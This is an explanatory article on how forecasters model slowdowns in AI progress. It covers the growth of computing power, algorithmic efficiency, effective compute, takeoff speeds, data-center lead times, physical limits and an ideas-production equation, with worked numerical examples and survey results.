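# Speed limits on AI progress: how forecasters model slowdowns in computing power and algorithms

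## What a speed limit on AI progress is, and how fast and slow scenarios differ

A speed limit on AI progress is anything that caps how fast AI systems become more capable. Some limits are physical, such as the years it takes to build a chip factory or a power station. Others arise when investors run short of money, businesses are slow to use new systems, or companies and governments adopt rules that slow progress. Forecasters care about these limits because AI progress over the past decade has depended on very fast growth in computing power and steadily better algorithms, and either could slow. Forecasters who model a slowdown estimate how much later AI would reach a given level of ability.

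### What goes into a better model

Compute is the amount of calculation that developers use to build or run AI systems. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers use training compute to produce a particular model by feeding data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its predictions improve. They use experimental compute to test research ideas, rather than for the final training run, and inference compute to run the finished model for customers or their own staff.

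All of this happens on much the same stock of chips, so a shortage forces trade-offs. A stock big enough to train a system can also run a great many copies of it. Tom Davidson, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrated this with a toy calculation in a 2023 talk at the AI company Anthropic. He estimated that the chips used to train a system able to automate AI research could then run data through it 40 million times a second.

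In the stage of training known as pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting "base model" predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its loss on that word is the natural logarithm of eight, about 2.1; at one in four the loss drops to about 1.4. Lower is better. (Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity.)

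Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate loss to compute. In the usual form, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by a fixed percentage each time compute grows tenfold. If that percentage is 11, the first tenfold increase removes 11% of the removable loss, and the next removes 11% of what is left. A developer therefore needs to multiply its compute every year to keep the loss falling at a steady pace, and holding compute constant at a high level is not enough. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, describes scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range but notes cases where the simple versions break down.

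Algorithmic progress lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute, and it includes better data and training methods. The classic measurement tracks the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012. According to figures that Genewein and colleagues collected, that compute has since fallen about threefold a year, mostly through many small changes that add up. Some gains come after the main training run. Davidson estimated that a single improvement in prompting, fine-tuning or the software around a model can match the benefit of increasing training compute more than fivefold within some domain, and occasionally more than twentyfold. Researchers can often develop such improvements without large experiments, so a compute shortage should slow this kind of progress less.

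Time horizon is easier to picture as an ability than loss is. It is the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. An agent with a three-hour horizon at 80% success finishes about four in five programming jobs that would take an expert three hours, however long the agent itself spends on them. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

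### Effective compute, and why a slowdown is not a halt

Forecasters usually combine the two main inputs into one number. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute (C):

effective compute = A × C

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP this year and will have 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP available for training next year. Its researchers also find ways to reach any given performance with a third of the compute. Next year's model will then be as good as one trained with this year's methods and 4 × 3 = 12 times this year's compute. The growth factors multiply because the better algorithms improve the use of every FLOP, including the added ones. Forecasters like to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale. In this example, 0.60 orders of magnitude from compute plus 0.48 from algorithms makes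 1.08 a year.

Genewein and colleagues split the growth of compute further, into two factors. The amount of calculation a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year, and spending on chips has grown about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying these by a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10 times a year. They stress that each factor is uncertain and that the true total may be higher.

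If spending stops growing while chips and algorithms keep improving, effective compute still grows by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year. A system that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute then arrives after 4.6 years instead of 2.9, a delay of 1.7 years. Genewein and colleagues also cite a faster estimate for algorithms, about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same freeze in spending causes a delay of 0.9 years (3.1 instead of 2.2). A compute slowdown therefore matters less when more of the progress comes from algorithms.

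The delay could be longer than that arithmetic suggests, because the calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate after compute slows. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments on the same chips, so if experiments become scarce, A slows along with C.

A slowdown in this sense is a lower growth rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes a complete halt, which is one of four scenarios for 2030 developed by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In this scenario, called "progress stalls", AI abilities plateau. The listed causes include diminishing returns from larger training runs, limited access to compute, a sharp fall in investment and a lack of algorithmic breakthroughs. A complete halt is hard to produce in the A × C framework. As the example showed, frozen spending would not cause one unless chips and algorithms also stopped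 improving. Progress could also halt if more effective compute no longer improved abilities.

The least settled question is how much more capable AI systems become as effective compute grows. Genewein and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. Exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear growth in capabilities if each equal step in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor, but it produces exponential growth if capabilities are proportional to compute. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every number above and still expect capabilities to grow at very different rates.

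### Bottlenecks, adoption and deliberate rules

People use "speed limit" for at least three things, and a forecast that mixes them up will go wrong.

Shortages of chips, electricity, money or data can slow the development of better AI systems, and so can waiting time. Davidson considered the need for expensive experiments the strongest objection to the idea that automated researchers would cause explosive progress, because millions of AI workers would be of little use while everyone waited weeks for a result. He did not think the objection was decisive, since those workers could also design better experiments and stop them sooner.

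Slow adoption delays AI's effects on the world without making the systems less capable. A company may have an AI that could handle its accounts and still need years to reorganise around it, which is one reason many economists expect strong AI and ordinary economic growth at the same time. Forecasts of GDP have to include this delay. It matters for forecasts of what the best model can do mainly if disappointing sales reduce the money for the next round of chips.

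Some speed limits are rules that people choose to impose. One such proposal, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been prominent since September 2026. A rule's effect depends on what it restricts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's released models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12, 2026. On its face, that order did not affect the growth of A or C, whereas a cap on the size of training runs would affect C directly.

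### Arrival dates and takeoff speeds

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It is separate from the date when AI reaches human level, so two forecasters can agree on that date and disagree completely about what happens in the year after.

Forecasters disagree widely about dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as an affordable system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk occupation.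 The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, put the date at 2050. The panel's milestone is harder to reach, but that hardly accounts for the 23-year gap.

The best-known definition of takeoff speed is economic. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 24 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of roughly 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" world would grow far faster than the world economy ever has. It counts as slow only because people would live through several years of upheaval before growth became more extreme.

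Davidson, who quotes this definition in the *Takeoff speeds report*, turned it into a ratio between successive doubling times. If output takes eight years to double and then two years to double again, the ratio is four, which counts as fast. Ratios of two or less count as slow. In 2017, Christiano guessed a ratio of about two. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of three or four, followed by ratios slightly below two, and put the chance of a ratio above eight at more than 20%. In the historical data Davidson used, all five doublings of world output since 1913 had ratios below two.

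Output is a late and indirect signal, though. Davidson noted that dangerous abilities could appear long before they affect GDP, and that physical capital can hold GDP back. In the growth model behind the report, unlimited cognitive labour alone raises output only about fourfold. The report's main measure is instead the number of years between when AI could first readily take over a fifth of all cognitive tasks and when it could first readily take over all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary workflow changes would be profitable and take less than a year. Davidson's central estimate was about three years, with systems far beyond human ability within another year, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten's account of the model.

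Researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, held an older view that AI would improve in a sudden jump. Someone would find a new kind of AI or a missing insight, and systems would go from well below human level to above it with little in between. Their most popular argument is that human and chimpanzee brains do not look different enough to explain why only humans can travel to the moon. If they are right, forecasters can learn very little about timing from curves of effective compute, and a limit on compute might not slow the jump at all. The argument rests on an intuition about evolution, and the record of many small algorithmic gains fits gradual progress better, although it cannot rule out a jump from a new method.

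The terminology makes this dispute harder to follow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses "slow takeoff" for continuous, observable progress, even when it keeps accelerating, and "fast takeoff" for discontinuous gains that happen faster than outsiders can observe them. Davidson's three-year takeoff counts as slow under these definitions.

A gradual takeoff can arrive sooner than a sudden one because early systems that help with research bring every later milestone forward. In a sudden-jump scenario, they contribute almost nothing until the breakthrough. Davidson similarly argued that, for a fixed amount of compute needed to train AGI, a faster takeoff goes with a later AGI. Speed limits that take effect early, such as a chip shortage in the next few years, mainly delay takeoff, while those that take effect only after AI systems do most of the research,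 such as the wait for experiments, mainly lengthen it. A longer takeoff gives people more time to notice clear evidence of danger and do safety work on systems that resemble the risky ones.

### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

Much of the survey evidence on the speed of progress uses three scenarios for 2030 from the Forecasting Research Institute. They describe what AI can do by then, but not how it gets there. The institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the moderate and rapid scenarios, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) relays the wording of the slow one. The institute has asked two groups how likely each scenario is. It surveyed the economists in its study between October 2025 and February 2026, and its standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in February and early March 2026.

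| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do | Panel experts (median) | Panel superforecasters (median) | Economists' study (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student; handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unloads dishwashers in some homes | 24% | 26% | 39% |
| Moderate | Runs semi-autonomous laboratories; completes five-day coding tasks; writes high-quality novels | 50% | 54% | 47% |
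| Rapid | Outperforms all software engineers; runs a business like a competent chief executive; controls robots that do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people | 20% | 15% | 14% |

The panel's columns do not add up to 100% because each entry is a separate median. The last column is an average, so part of the gap between it and the others comes from comparing an average with medians. Economists' responses differ even when medians are compared, with a median for the rapid scenario of 10% in the economists' study and 20% on the panel. The samples differ in make-up and timing, so this difference may not mean that economists changed their minds.

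One earlier statistic from the panel can't be read as a probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* points out that the statistic came from a question about what share of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid". Someone who thinks rapid progress is 30% likely might give a quite different answer to that question.

AI keeps improving even in the slow scenario, and the rapid scenario is not a takeoff in Christiano's sense. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if progress to 2030 is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, a rate at which output doubles in about 14 years. These experts can imagine machines that outperform every software engineer in an economy that never comes close to doubling in four years. They must therefore expect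 slow adoption and physical bottlenecks to limit growth greatly.

The probabilities are also likely too cautious by now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more. The panel's median expert, for example, predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. With more than seven months left, METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

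### The steps of a slowdown forecast

Someone who wants a number for the effect of a speed limit has to work through roughly these steps, in this order:

1. Project the growth of compute from spending, chip supply and power, allowing for lead time, the delay between deciding to buy or build capacity and being able to use it.
2. Decide how algorithmic progress responds when compute, and with it experimental compute, grows more slowly.
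3. Multiply the two into effective compute and read off how much later each milestone arrives.
4. Add AI systems that do AI research, including the software feedback loop, in which they improve the algorithms that make better AI systems on a fixed stock of chips.
5. Run the whole model with fast and slow settings to find out which assumptions move the answer.
6. Allow for slow adoption and for investors who may stop paying.
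7. Estimate the effect of any deliberate rule, starting from the input it restricts.
8. Check the result against the record of compute, loss, time horizons and earlier forecasts.

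## How to project the growth of computing power

The compute in a training run depends on how much a developer spends on compute in a year, how much calculation each dollar buys, and what share of that calculation goes into the run:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × training share

Forecasters project the factors separately because they stop growing at different times. Spending can grow until investors refuse to pay more, and FLOP per dollar can grow until chip designers run out of improvements, but the share cannot exceed 100%.

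### Spending, FLOP per dollar and the training share

Most of the figures forecasters use come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is roughly tripling each year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

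The industry as a whole is growing more slowly than the leading developers. BloombergNEF's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* puts capital spending by the 14 largest publicly owned data center operators at close to $750 billion in 2026, about 1.7 times the 2025 figure. A forecast of the best model should start from the leading developers' spending, but these developers buy and rent from the same supply of chips as everyone else, so they can outgrow the industry only until they have taken most of that supply.

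FLOP per dollar is a chip's speed multiplied by its working life and divided by its price. In a forecasting model that Epoch AI published in 2023, working life depends on how fast chips improve. Owners replace a chip after three years if new ones get 30% faster every year, and after 12 years if new ones get no faster. Longer use would therefore partly offset a stall in chip design, since each chip would do up to four times as much work before its owner replaced it. But that extra work would be spread over the chip's longer life, so it would do little to help a developer who wants a bigger training run next year.

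There is little evidence on what share of compute goes to training. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that, across the industry, training, experiments and inference each used roughly a third of AI's electricity. By either account, developers could have moved more compute into training.

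### Electricity, chips, data and delays between chips

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) is the best-known study of physical limits, and people still quote its ceiling even though the study is now dated. It examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year to the end of the decade, given limits on electricity, chip manufacturing and data, as well as the "latency wall", a limit set by communication delays. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, as big a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. Electricity would probably run short first, followed by chips.

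That ceiling is easier to picture as a number of chips. The usual unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 30% of that during training. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lasting 100 days would need about 77 million of them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world had just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, drawing more than 10 gigawatts (GW). At the same power per chip, the run would draw about 50 GW. New York State's demand peaks at around 31 GW, according to the estimate Epoch AI uses for comparison. Newer chips will do the same work with less electricity, but the scale of this demand explains why Epoch AI put power first.

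**Electricity.** Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It lists one former record holder, the New Carlisle data center that Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1.1 GW of power, the equivalent of 700,000 H100s and a capital cost of $35 billion. Building a single site able to handle the 77-million-chip run would take just under seven more doublings from New Carlisle's capacity, or four years at the recent pace. Developers could also split the run between sites, but they would need very fast links between them. BloombergNEF counted more than 23 GW of capacity under construction worldwide for data centers of every kind at the end of September 2025, about three-quarters of it in the United States.

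An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, joined by a step called advanced packaging. Memory and packaging, rather than processors, held back production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Such bottlenecks can ease quickly. Broadcom, which makes Google's custom AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Whether chips limit the largest run in 2030 depends almost entirely on how fast the world's stock grows. If it grows 2.6 times a year from 15 million, it would reach about 690 million in January 2030, and the largest run would need 11% of it. If it grows only 1.5 times a year, that run would need every AI chip in the world.

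**Data.** Developers who divide their compute efficiently between a larger model and more training text increase both at about the same rate. Compute is proportional to model size times the amount of text, so a hundredfold increase in compute needs only ten times as much text. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* therefore argued in 2023 that data would limit AI progress later than compute would. It cited an estimate that low-quality internet text would last until at least 2030 and possibly 2050. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out sooner, between about 2027 and 2029. A training run on the scale of the 2030 ceiling would use 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, as The Decoder noted, and so about 100 times its data. Developers would have to make up much of the shortfall with images, video or text written by AI systems. Nobody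 has shown that a token from these sources is as useful for training at that scale as a token of good human writing.

**Delays between chips.** In each training step, the chips process parts of a batch of data, exchange results and update the model before starting the next batch. The exchange takes some minimum time however many chips take part, so only a limited number of steps fit into a few months. Developers can use bigger batches and fewer steps, but past some size the extra data in a batch adds little. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch AI paper, chips of that period spend more time moving data than calculating beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the latency wall is near 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The wall is a hundred times higher than the 2030 ceiling, but the inefficiency starts well below that ceiling.

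### Why growth slows before it reaches a physical ceiling

Forecasters can use a ceiling for 2030 to judge how far compute could grow, but it gives them little basis for predicting how fast anyone will pay to get there. In 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth would slow well before developers hit a hard limit, because each increase in scale takes longer to build than the last. They measure this by lead time, which they define as the time from planning a new AI model to deploying it.

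| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 | Cloud companies take reservations hours or days ahead |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | Negotiation and delivery; Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Construction, though xAI finished its first Colossus site in 122 days |
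| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Construction in phases, and new power supply |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | 12–18 months for delivery of equipment, then installation and tuning |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | Permits, then about three years of construction |

Investment rises about ten-thousandfold from the top of the table to the bottom, and lead time rises by four to five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year of lead time.

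Long lead times alone would not slow growth if investors ordered everything at once. Edelman and Ho think investors won't do this, because nobody knows how much revenue the extra compute will bring in. The second phase of Colossus cost nearly $10 billion in hardware, and a thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times more. In an economic model called GATE, it is optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but Edelman and Ho call this result dubious. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors risk far less money if they expand tenfold, sell the resulting products and then decide whether to continue.

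Investing in stages makes the delays add up. Suppose an investor has to wait two years to see the results of the first tenfold expansion, three for the second and four for the third. A thousandfold increase then takes nine years. It would have taken six if each wait had stayed at two years.

Edelman and Ho applied the argument to OpenAI, which they estimated had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2 times a year. Extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they expected lengthening lead times to delay it until around 2035. The delay is sensitive to how steeply lead times rise, and their figures for this are inconsistent. They mostly use a year per factor of ten, but when discussing the uncertainty they give eight months and say that four is plausible.

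They also list ways they could be wrong. With better benchmarks, investors might know what a system will earn before anyone deploys it. Builders can apply for permits before they have the money. Governments could pay for a crash programme, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Colossus shows that at least one company could build a large site in a small fraction of the normal time, although a chip factory is much harder to rush.

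The most serious challenge to the argument is what buyers have done since. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026), a news digest, reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares lists about $895 billion of committed spending, nearly all of it on compute, against $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter. At the current rate of about $40 billion a year, the commitments would take 22 years to spend. If spending keeps growing fourfold a year, they would take about two and a half, which is close to the lead time for a very large data center. Anthropic appears to have responded to longer lead times by ordering further ahead, without waiting to see what each round earned. If other developers can do the same, and their lenders and suppliers let them, lead times will slow growth less than Edelman and Ho expected. But overbuilding remains a risk, and a company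 that orders years ahead discovers it later and at greater cost.

### Why training compute can keep growing after total compute slows

The lead-time argument applies to all the compute a developer owns or rents. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. If a developer's total compute grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, its largest training runs can keep growing fivefold only if their share of that compute becomes about 2.3 times larger each year.

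If training compute grows fivefold a year while total compute grows more slowly, a developer that starts with 10% of its compute in training reaches 100% in 2.8 years, and one that starts with a third reaches it in 1.3 years. Edelman and Ho therefore expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years after growth in total compute slowed. In practice, developers would stop well before 100%, because they still need compute for experiments and customers.

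Customer demand may stop them sooner than that. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) processed worldwide was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them at a fixed model size grew 3.4 times. The comparison is rough, partly because only the companies know how large the models processing those tokens are. But if demand is growing faster than supply, a developer loses sales with every chip it moves into training, and sales help pay for its next chips.

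Fivefold growth in training compute doesn't show that the supply of compute is growing as fast. Training may be taking up a growing share of the supply, and that share may be close to its limit.

### Where growth stands at the end of 2026

New capacity is growing much more slowly than it did three years ago. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Juniewicz and You estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived just after ChatGPT. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 aren't statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter ending in July.

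These figures describe sales, but a forecaster also needs the total stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, an average that includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. It is already close, having grown 2.6 times in the latest year Epoch AI measured.

Spending and chip prices give a rough check. Multiplying BloombergNEF's figure for the rise in capital spending, 1.7-fold, by the 1.5-fold yearly gain in calculation per dollar that Genewein and colleagues use gives about 2.5-fold growth. The close match is partly luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings and ordinary servers. The same arithmetic implies slower growth in 2027. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in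 2027. If the 2027 total is only a little above $1 trillion, spending will have grown 1.3-fold, and new capacity would grow about twofold.

In November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gave a much higher number. It estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times while raw compute grew 2.6 times. The two rates can differ because, besides doing arithmetic, a chip has to fetch the model's internal numbers from memory to write each new token. *Is a compute crunch coming?* gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion of these numbers, which take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so a single pass through the model takes about 0.9 milliseconds. Memory speed limits that pass, so faster arithmetic would not shorten it.

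The rack can serve many users in a single pass. When each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at about 870 simultaneous users. Below that number, better memory raises output even if FLOP per second stays the same. Memory bandwidth has been growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, compared with 3.4 for compute. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that also counts communication between chips, which FLOP figures leave out.

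The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In May, *Is a compute crunch coming?* modelled inference capacity as growing 3.4 times a year, because it projected that compute would become the limit in the long run. The 4.6 figure comes from a different method and a single year. That figure belongs in estimates of how many AI agents can work at once, including agents that do AI research, rather than in the formula for training compute.

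### Exponential growth, a sudden break or gradual saturation

Forecasters have to continue these trends somehow, and the shape they choose can matter more than the starting numbers.

The simplest projection is a steady exponential, in which compute grows by the same factor every year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued in 2025 that existing trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all continue to 2030. It listed the most likely causes of a departure from these trends: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and substantial automation of AI research, which could speed up growth.

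Other forecasters model an abrupt slowdown at a particular date. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, repeating the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

With gradual saturation, growth slows a little more each year as spending nears a cap. The 2023 model from Epoch AI uses this formula:

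actual spending = L × (1 − e^(−v/L))

Here v is what developers would spend if nothing held them back, and L is the cap. While v is small, actual spending is almost equal to v. When v reaches the cap, actual spending is 63% of the cap, and it flattens out as v grows further. The model sets the cap as a share of world output, with an 80% range from 0.0137% to 1.46% for a single training run. In 2023 that range was $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. The model therefore has spending level off, but at a very uncertain level.

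In the table below, training compute starts at 1 at the end of 2026, growing fivefold a year. For the break, growth becomes 3.5 times slower after 2028, or about 1.6-fold a year. For saturation, spending is capped at 100 times its 2026 level, and FLOP per dollar keeps improving 1.5-fold a year. The extra row, "share runs out", assumes that total compute grows 2.5-fold a year throughout and that developers double the share used for training each year until 2028, when they can raise it no further.

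| Curve | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 | 3,125 | 15,625 |
| Gradual saturation | 4.9 | 24 | 105 | 361 | 751 | 1,145 |
| Share runs out | 5 | 25 | 63 | 156 | 391 | 977 |
| Break after 2028 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 63 | 99 | 157 |

The forecasts are almost identical until 2028. By 2032 the highest is about a hundred times the lowest.

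The steady exponential is the hardest to defend as a forecast of training compute to 2032. Once the training share stops rising, total compute would have to grow fivefold a year to sustain it, twice as fast as chip sales are growing now. Even forecasters who expect total compute to grow exponentially should therefore project a slowdown in training compute, and in this example their forecast would be nearly the same as the one from saturation.

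Of the other two projections, the lead-time argument supports gradual saturation over a sharp break, because delays lengthen with every expansion. A sharp break would need a sudden cause, such as a funding crash or a legal cap on training runs. Forecasters who expect such a break should name the cause, because otherwise the date is just a guess.

### How a wrong choice would show

Training compute itself gives poor early warning of a slowdown. In the example, gradual saturation produces yearly growth factors of 4.9, 4.8, 4.4, 3.4, 2.1 and 1.5. Epoch AI's confidence interval for the historical rate is four to six, so growth would not fall clearly below trend until 2030. A break after 2028 would be visible in 2029. In either case, anyone who had planned around the wrong curve would already have lost two or three years.

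Chip sales would show earlier whether growth in computing power is slowing. If quarterly additions don't pick up once Nvidia reports Rubin sales, it will be hard to argue that there was only a lull between chip generations, or to keep projecting steady 2.5-fold growth. If additions jump, forecasts that computing power will level off at a low cap will be hard to defend.

Construction gives the earliest warning of a slowdown, because data centers take two or three years to build and those that will matter in 2029 have to be under way now. A single quarter's figures are too noisy to show a trend. BloombergNEF found that more than 3.8 GW of capacity entered construction in the third quarter of 2025, which was 58% above the quarterly average for the decade but 16% below the previous quarter. Several falling quarters in a row would be stronger evidence of a slowdown, especially if spending fell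 too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Beyond that point, the companies can keep building at the same pace only by drawing on their savings or raising outside funding.

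## How to model algorithmic progress when computing power slows

The earlier delay calculations kept the yearly rate of algorithmic progress fixed when compute slowed. A forecaster can instead make that rate depend on research inputs such as experimental compute. In the example below, compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, and after three years the two methods give estimates of effective compute that differ by a factor of seven.

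### The ideas-production equation

Forecasters who tie algorithms to research usually borrow an equation from economics. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy doing more research would grow faster. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified model that fitted it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the central equation to AI:

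dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

- **dA/dt** is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, rises. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".
- **E** is experimental compute. In Jones's version, the number of researchers stands here.
- **λ** (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the speed of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling E raises it only 1.4 times, because some of the extra experiments repeat each other.
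- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For a given E, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

If β were zero, a constant research effort would produce steady exponential growth. With any positive β, keeping the same percentage growth takes more and more research. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Chip density kept growing about 35% a year for decades, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. That works out to a β of about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, Jones gets a β of about 3, assuming λ is 1.

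### What happens to algorithms when experimental compute slows

Write g for the growth rate of A. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives g ∝ E^λ / A^β, so more experimental compute pushes g up and every improvement in A pushes it down. The growth rate of g itself is then

λ × (growth rate of E) − β × g

When g is high, the second term outweighs the first and g falls. When g is low, it rises. It settles where the two terms cancel:

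g = (λ/β) × (growth rate of E)

The ratio λ/β, which forecasters often call the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research input. Jones's figures imply a ratio of about 5 for Moore's Law and 1/3 for the US economy. For AI, Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95, based on OpenAI.

Suppose experimental compute grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings. A then doubles 1.9 times a year and grows by a factor of 3.7. If compute growth halves to one doubling a year, A doubles only 0.95 times a year and grows by a factor of 1.9.

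When compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows gradually. With λ at 1, two-thirds of the drop in g comes in the first year and six-sevenths within two. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this transition because they estimate that its half-life is a matter of months. Ignoring it is fine for a forecast to 2035, but could noticeably distort one that covers only the next two years.

If E freezes completely, growth in A gradually falls to zero, because developers can still run as many experiments each year as before. With the same settings, A would grow 2.3-fold in the first year of the freeze, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

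The equation leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that gives researchers about two-thirds of the weight and experimental compute one-third, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. The table compares the options, and in every row A was growing 3.7-fold a year before the slowdown. The last column assumes that training compute slows in the same way as experimental compute. The figures leave out the transition to slower growth.

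| What drives algorithms | Yearly growth in A after compute growth halves | Yearly growth in A long after compute freezes | Growth in effective compute over three years of halved compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed rate) | 3.7-fold | 3.7-fold | 420-fold |
| Researchers and experimental compute | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 130-fold |
| Experimental compute alone | 1.9-fold | None | 58-fold |

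Without any slowdown, effective compute would have grown about 3,300-fold.

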